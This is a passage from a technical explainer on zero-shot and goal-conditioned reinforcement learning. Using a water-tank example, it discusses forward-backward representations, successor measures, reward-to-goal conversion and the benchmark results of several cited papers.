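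GenZ-LTL's timeout has a similar weakness. The published procedure adds each abandoned task to a list and never removes it. If one task in 1,000 takes unusually long, a robot has a 63% chance of abandoning at least one within its first 1,000 tasks. If the instruction offers no alternative, as with reaching blue and green again and again, the program then reports failure. The procedure exempts accepting states, which is necessary for instructions such as staying in yellow, where a task that never ends is a sign of success.

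### What finite experience can establish

Many instructions can be completed, such as "visit blue and then green". An ordinary finite automaton can represent this one, and it stays in its accepting state once it gets there. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on such tasks and end each episode when the automaton accepts or rejects. They prove that if an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for ordinary rewards from a limited amount of experience, it can also do so for these tasks in the same environment.

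No such guarantee exists for endless instructions in general. Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that an agent can reliably learn a nearly optimal policy for a temporal-logic formula only if the formula can be checked within a fixed number of steps. The difficulty comes from very rare events. If a robot repeats a loop forever with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per lap, it is certain to fail eventually, so its probability of satisfying the instruction is 0. With no chance of failure, that probability is 1, but a million laps of each loop would almost certainly look the same. Knowing the smallest nonzero probability in the environment would help, because the agent could then rule out anything rarer.

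A well-known theorem about goal-reaching agents has the same limit. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals nearly as reliably as possible. It proves that an experimenter can work out the probability of each outcome of each action from the agent's choices.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a tank with its valve shut at level 5 leaks 10% of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to shut the valve at level 5 a hundred times and get either at most k leaks or more than k, whichever it prefers. A competent agent aims for "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is around 10. The experimenter can estimate the probability of a leak from the value of k at which the agent switches, and longer sequences make the estimate more precise.

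The theorem's goals use three operators: now, next and eventually. A goal can have up to n of these steps in sequence and can include alternatives joined by "or". Every such goal can be completed in finite time. Goals can't use "always", so the theorem doesn't cover "keep the level between 4 and 6", "eventually 5 forever" or "fill and empty again and again".

An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without being able to follow any lasting instruction indefinitely. It must still be able to stay at a level for a long finite time, since "eventually 5, next 5, next 5" and so on is an allowed goal. With n = 1,000, it must hold level 5 for up to 1,000 steps where this is possible, but the condition does not require it to hold that level any longer.

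Someone who has recovered the environment's transition probabilities through the theorem could still use them to plan for a maintenance task, such as staying in a band. But these probabilities are estimates, and if they are accurate only to within 0.001, the planner can't tell a policy that never leaves the band from one that leaves it about once every 1,000 steps.

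## Stating the wish as a reward

A single goal state can't express a band or a walking speed, but a reward can. The tank's owner could give the agent a reward of 1 for every step the tank is between levels 4 and 6, or subtract the squared distance from level 5 at every step. A designer who wants a goal-conditioned agent to act on such a reward can try to rewrite the reward as a goal, or can pretrain the agent for rewards from the start.

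### Rewriting a reward as a goal

The ICLR Blogposts article proves that any discounted reward problem is equivalent to reaching one goal in a modified environment. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so a designer may first have to rescale them. The modified environment has two extra states, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. If the agent's current state and action earn a reward of r, one of three things happens next:

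| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The environment moves on as usual | γ |
| The run ends in success | (1 − γ)r |
| The run ends in failure | (1 − γ)(1 − r) |

The proof adds up the ways to succeed. To end in success at step t, the run must first survive t steps, which has probability γᵗ. It must then end in success, which has probability (1 − γ)r_t. Over all steps, this gives

Pr(success) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

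The right-hand side is the ordinary discounted return multiplied by a constant, so the policy most likely to reach the success state is also the best policy for the original reward.

For the tank, let r be 1 between levels 4 and 6 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Each step then has a 10% chance of ending the run, and the run succeeds if the level is in bounds at that moment. A policy that never leaves the band always succeeds. One that stays in the band for ten steps and then leaves for good succeeds 65% of the time, and one that is outside at every second step succeeds 53% of the time. The continuing wish has become the one-time goal of being in bounds when the run ends. Because that moment is unpredictable, the only way to achieve the goal is to be in bounds as often as possible.

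The equivalence holds only if the goal-reaching agent doesn't discount. If it does, the two discount factors multiply. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that works on a reward problem with the same factor behaves as if the factor were 0.98, which cuts its planning horizon from 100 steps to about 50. The designer can partly compensate by ending runs less often, but the horizon can't exceed the limit set by the agent's own discount factor.

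### Why a trained goal-reacher can't use the rewritten goal

The theorem doesn't enable an agent that has already learned to reach water levels to keep the level within a band. The agent's goals are levels from 0 to 10, and the success state isn't one of them, so the owner can't enter it as a goal and the agent has never practiced reaching it.

The modified environment also depends on the reward. A run that ends at level 3 fails if the owner wants the level between 4 and 6, but succeeds if the owner wants it between 2 and 3. Each new wish changes where the same action leads, so what the agent learned about reaching success for one band can be wrong for another. The designer can simulate the random endings in software and train the agent there, but only after the owner has stated the wish, which removes the main advantage of pretraining.

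Training in the modified environment is also harder. In the original problem, the agent receives a reward at every step. In the modified one, with γ = 0.99, it finds out how good its state was only once every 100 steps on average, and only as a success or a failure. Hindsight relabelling doesn't help much, because a copied episode with level 5 as its goal teaches the agent about level 5, not about the success state.

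The article tests the conversion on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The reward is 0 at the goal, −100 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, learned from 100,000 recorded steps in the original grid, and four goal-reaching methods learned from the same number in the modified grid. Q-learning quickly reached a success rate of 100%, and the other four struggled to match it. Adding relabelling to one of them made almost no difference.

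Rescaling probably made this test harder. It turns the rewards into 1 at the goal, 0.99 on an ordinary cell and 0 on the cliff. A run that ends at the goal is then only one percentage point more likely to count as a success than one that ends on an ordinary cell, and an agent needs hundreds of completed runs to detect that difference.

The goal-reaching approach did better in River Swim, where an agent moves along a chain of positions and chance can interfere with its moves. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the far right end and a distracting reward of 0.005 for moving left anywhere else. In short rivers, Q-learning learned faster and earned more than its goal-conditioned version. In longer rivers with longer horizons, the goal-conditioned version did as well or better, possibly because it explored more. Neither experiment tested an agent that had learned its goals before it got the reward.

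### Counting visits once for every reward

A more practical approach is to learn something in advance that works for any reward. The successor measure does this for a single policy. It gives the discounted number of future visits to each state, and as Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the policy's value for any state-based reward follows by multiplication:

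value from s = Σ (discounted visits to x, starting from s) × (reward at x)

The sum runs over all states x. Suppose a policy fills the tank to level 5 and then shuts the valve. From level 3, with γ = 0.9 and no leak, its discounted visits are 1 to level 3, 0.9 to level 4 and 8.1 to level 5. These three numbers are enough to score the policy for very different wishes:

| Reward per step | Value from level 3 |
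|---|---|
| 1 at level 5 | 8.1 |
| 1 at levels 4, 5 and 6 | 9.0 |
| Minus the squared distance from level 5 | −4.9 |

Reaching a single goal is the special case in which only one state has a reward. Because the successor measure counts every visit to that state, this objective rewards occupancy, the time the agent spends there, and not just the first arrival.

The same counts also separate arriving from staying. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, use a ratio that equals the discounted first arrival:

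E[γ^T] = (visits to g, starting from s) / (visits to g, starting from g)

From level 3, the ratio for level 5 is 8.1/10 = 0.81, which is 0.9², the correct score for arriving after two steps. The denominator measures how well the policy stays at the goal after arriving. It is 10 for a policy that stays forever, 5.26 for one that has to leave and return every second step, and 1 for one that leaves and never comes back.

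A successor measure describes only one policy, but the owner wants the best policy for a given reward. One could store the counts for many policies and search through them, but the search takes longer with more policies.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid the search by giving every reward a code that also selects a policy. Their method trains two neural networks that each output a list of d numbers. The *backward* network B takes a state x. The *forward* network F takes the current state s, an action a and a task code z, which is also a list of d numbers. Below, a dot between two lists means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

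Training aims to satisfy two conditions for every code z:

- F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x) equals the discounted visits to x if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Here ρ(x) is the share of the training data recorded in state x.
- Policy z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

When a user supplies a reward r, a program computes its code by averaging over the training data:

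z = Σ ρ(x) × r(x) × B(x)

With this code, F(s, a, z) · z is the sum of visits times rewards, which is the value of action a under policy z for reward r. Policy z therefore always picks the action that maximizes this value. Such a policy is optimal because no change to any of its actions can improve it.

Training uses no rewards. The program draws random codes and recorded steps, then adjusts both networks so that their predictions fit a recursion in which the visits counted from now on equal one for the current state plus γ times the visits counted from the next state. Every recorded step is useful because it visits some state.

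### Codes for a goal, a band and a speed

The owner can now state wishes that a single goal couldn't express:

| Wish | Reward | Task code |
|---|---|---|
| Reach level 5 and stay | 1 at level 5 | B(5) |
| Reach level 5 and avoid level 0 | 1 at level 5, a penalty at level 0 | B(5) − λB(0) |
| Keep the level between 4 and 6 | 1 in the band | the sum of B over all recorded states in the band |
| Walk at a target speed | grows with speed up to the target | the average of reward × B over all recorded states |

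The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying a whole code by a positive number doesn't change which action scores highest.

Encoding the band as B(4) + B(5) + B(6) can give the levels unequal rewards. Suppose the training data contains level 4 half as often as level 5 or level 6. Adding one copy of each code then makes level 4 worth twice as much as the others, so the agent prefers the edge of the band. Summing over all recorded states in the band corrects this, because level 4 then enters the sum half as often.

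A reward for speed does not require a particular posture, unlike a goal defined as a complete state recorded in mid-stride, so the robot can keep receiving the reward while its legs move.

Touati and Ollivier tested goal-reaching in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough d, their method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. It also performed tasks that those agents can't take on after training, such as avoiding forbidden places and heading for the nearer of two goals. The code for the two-goal task is the sum of the codes for each goal, although the best values are not the sum of the values for each goal.

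### Standing, walking and running

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, ran a much larger test that included several continuing wishes. Standing required an upright torso and, for the two-legged walker, a minimum height. Walking and running required a minimum speed. For the cheetah, the reward grew in proportion to forward speed, up to 2 metres per second for walking and 10 for running.

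The agents first learned from recorded movements without rewards. The program then received 10,000 recorded states labelled with their rewards, computed the task code and ran the policy without further training. The table gives average scores over ten runs for training data from three exploration methods, RND, APS and Proto. A perfect score is 1,000, or 1 for each step of an episode.

| Task | RND data | APS data | Proto data |
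|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 890 | 822 | 902 |
| Walker, walk | 760 | 817 | 917 |
| Walker, run | 388 | 346 | 336 |
| Cheetah, walk | 827 | 844 | 908 |
| Cheetah, run | 247 | 267 | 210 |
| Quadruped, stand | 815 | 924 | 287 |
| Quadruped, walk | 528 | 712 | 280 |
| Quadruped, run | 429 | 476 | 137 |

These scores add up rewards over the whole episode, so they roughly measure time at goal. A walker that scores 890 for standing can't have spent most of the episode on the ground. Over all 13 tasks in the study, forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a conventional algorithm trained separately for each task on the same data, using that task's reward. The quadruped's standing score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a related method with random, untrained state features scored even higher on the RND and APS data.

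An agent whose only input is a goal state can't take this test, since none of the rewards specifies a goal state. The closest comparison is with methods that learn about goals or distances between states in pretraining but can still accept a reward afterwards. One, HILP, arranges states in an abstract space so that distances reflect travel times, and trains policies to move in every direction through that space. Given a reward, it picks the direction that fits best. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) compares HILP and a similar method, ICVF, with forward-backward learning. The table gives average scores over four tasks per robot.

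| Robot | HILP | ICVF | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 393 | 619 | 400 |
| Cheetah | 116 | 187 | 271 |
| Quadruped | 352 | 546 | 246 |

ICVF did best on two of the three robots, so learning about goals in pretraining doesn't prevent an agent from maintaining a posture or a speed later. It matters more that the agent can accept a reward as its instruction. But these scores depend heavily on training details. Forward-backward agents averaged 606 on the quadruped in Touati and colleagues' tests with RND data, but 246 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Zheng and colleagues built every method from scratch, with shared settings where possible, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results.

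Accepting any reward can also make an agent worse at reaching goals. In Stojanovic and Proutiere's tests with a four-legged robot, forward-backward agents reached their goals in 47% of episodes in a medium maze and 21% in a large one. For HIQL, a method designed for reaching goals, the rates were 93% and 73%. But HIQL also chooses intermediate subgoals, and without them its rates fell to 73% and 23%, so the subgoals explain nearly all of the difference in the large maze.

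Stojanovic and Proutiere's own method adds subgoals to a forward-backward representation. It looks for places worth visiting before switching to the policy for the full reward. It reached 87% of goals in the medium maze and 66% in the large one. It also had the highest average return when the researchers spread rewards over several regions instead of a single goal. The goal tests counted only arrivals, so they don't show whether the robots could stay.

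### How much a code can hold

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least one number for every state-action pair, so a list of d numbers can't describe every reward exactly if d is smaller than that. The tank has 11 levels and three valve settings, so it needs 33 numbers, or 11 if rewards depend only on the level. A robot with continuous positions and speeds would need infinitely many. With any smaller representation, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

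This is a worst case, and useful wishes may need far fewer numbers. Touati and colleagues give the example of an agent that can step left or right on a ring of n positions. With successor features, a related method, the agent can reach any position using only two features, the sine and cosine of its position. But these two features can't express a reward for being at either of two opposite positions, because the two contributions cancel. The resulting code is zero, which leaves the agent without an instruction.

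Small representations tend to keep the broad outline of a reward and lose its local detail. In Touati and Ollivier's grid maze, an agent with representation dimension d = 25 often stopped next to its goal. Such an agent would hold its position perfectly but spend no time at the goal. Losing this detail matters less when the target is a wide band than when it is an exact level, although the agent may misjudge where the band ends.

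If the designer knows which part of the state future wishes will be about, the backward network can take only that part as input. For Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier used only the character's position on the screen. The representation then has less to store and still covers every reward that depends only on position, however complicated, but it can't express wishes about anything else.

Making d larger has a drawback too. In a small maze with 104 cells, Di Ventura and colleagues found that larger representations reduced the error from representing the successor measure with too few numbers, but were learned with more error. The total error stayed roughly similar across the methods they compared.

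Even with enough numbers, the guarantee for imperfect training is useful only if the errors are very small. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the predicted visits, divided by ρ, are off by at most ε on average, the policy's return is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible for rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.98, those predictions average 50, so a 1% error means ε = 0.5 and the bound is 75. A perfect policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of only 50. The good benchmark results are therefore much better than the theory guarantees.

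### Does the training settle down?

Zheng and colleagues also question whether forward-backward training converges. The forward network both predicts where each policy will go and determines what that policy does, so an update that improves a prediction can change the policy and make the prediction wrong again. In ordinary value learning with a fixed policy, every update shrinks the distance to a unique correct answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that forward-backward updates don't have this property in general, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply, though training may still converge.

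They then tested a problem with three states and three actions. From the starting state, one action leads back to the start and the other two each lead to a different absorbing state. After 100,000 training updates, the error in the predicted visit ratios was still about 0.04. Rescaling all the rewards or adding a constant to them should change the optimal values by an amount that can be calculated exactly, but the predicted values changed by slightly different amounts.

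Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts visits only for the behavior that produced the training data. That behavior doesn't change, so the predictions have a fixed target. In the three-state problem, all the measured errors fell below one millionth within 40,000 updates. The one-step method scored higher than the original in eight of ten benchmark domains. The average score rose from 271 to 378 for the cheetah and from 246 to 645 for the quadruped, but fell slightly for the walker.

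As Di Ventura and colleagues point out, the simpler, one-step method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy. It picks the action that would be best if the agent then went back to behaving as it did in the training data. This can be a serious problem for wishes that require sustained care. Suppose an agent can step onto a narrow platform, which earns 1 per step, or onto a wide floor, which earns 0.3. In the training data, the agent fell off the platform half the time at each step and never got back on. With γ = 0.9, that behavior makes the platform worth 1.8 on arrival and the floor worth 3, so the method chooses the floor, even though a careful agent could stay on the platform and earn 10.

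In the water tank, the same method works well even if the training data comes from random valve settings. At the target level of 5, shutting the valve keeps the water there for one more step, and random behavior is more likely to revisit level 5 from there than from level 4 or 6. The agent therefore shuts the valve, then faces the same choice and shuts it again.

### What pretraining fixes in advance

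A task code can select only behavior that the training data supports. The quadruped's low scores with the Proto data are probably an example, since TD3 also did poorly on those tasks even though it was given the reward. For a continuing wish, the data needs to show what different actions do near the states the agent has to hold, and how to recover from the disturbances that will occur there. It doesn't need to contain long stays in those states, because the recursion can combine single steps into a long prediction.

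The discount factor is also fixed during pretraining. Touati and colleagues used 0.98 for their walking robots, which corresponds to a planning horizon of 50 steps. Exits from a band that happen much later than that therefore hardly affect the agent's choices. A user who needs a more far-sighted agent has to pretrain it again with a higher discount factor.

### Wishes that are not sums of rewards

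Some requirements concern the overall pattern of an agent's visits to states and can't be written as a reward for each step. Suppose a building has two identical pumps, one of which must run at every step, and the owner wants them to wear out evenly. If running one pump earns more reward than running the other, the best policy always runs that pump. If the rewards are equal, every division of the work earns the same total, including one that uses only one pump. So no choice of rewards makes an even division the only best policy.

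*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such requirements. A *general utility* is any smooth function of the discounted visits, so it can reward an even spread of visits or a close match to another agent's behavior. The ordinary method can miss the best policy for these tasks because it may only learn policies that always take the same action in the same state. With the two pumps, such a policy would always run the same one.

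The soft version adds a bonus for random behavior during pretraining. The length of the task code then controls how random the policy is, from completely random at length zero to almost deterministic near length 1. When a user specifies a utility, the program tries many codes, estimates the visits each would produce and keeps the code with the highest utility. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training and enough capacity, some code comes as close as desired to the best policy for any such utility, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the search will find it.

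They tested 1,024 codes per task in a simple environment where the agent moves once to a point on a plane and then stays there forever. The table gives average scores over three runs. Both methods used a separate model to estimate the visits.

| Task | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exploring as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
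| Imitating a partly random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Obeying a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The constraint result is the most relevant to keeping a quantity within limits but the least certain, with a margin of ±0.52. The soft version also did better at exploration and imitation on more complex simulated robots, but the researchers didn't test constraints on those robots.

General utilities still can't specify the tank's 20-step cycle, because the number of visits to each level doesn't show their order or timing. The cycle visits levels 0 and 10 once per lap and every level in between twice. A 40-step cycle that pauses for one step at every level spends the same share of its time at each level as the 20-step cycle does. An owner could tell the two apart by adding a clock to the state before pretraining, so that being full at step 10 and being full at step 20 count as different states. The owner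 could then use an ordinary reward for being at level 10 at step 10 of each cycle and at level 0 at step 20, and a forward-backward agent could act on it without further training.
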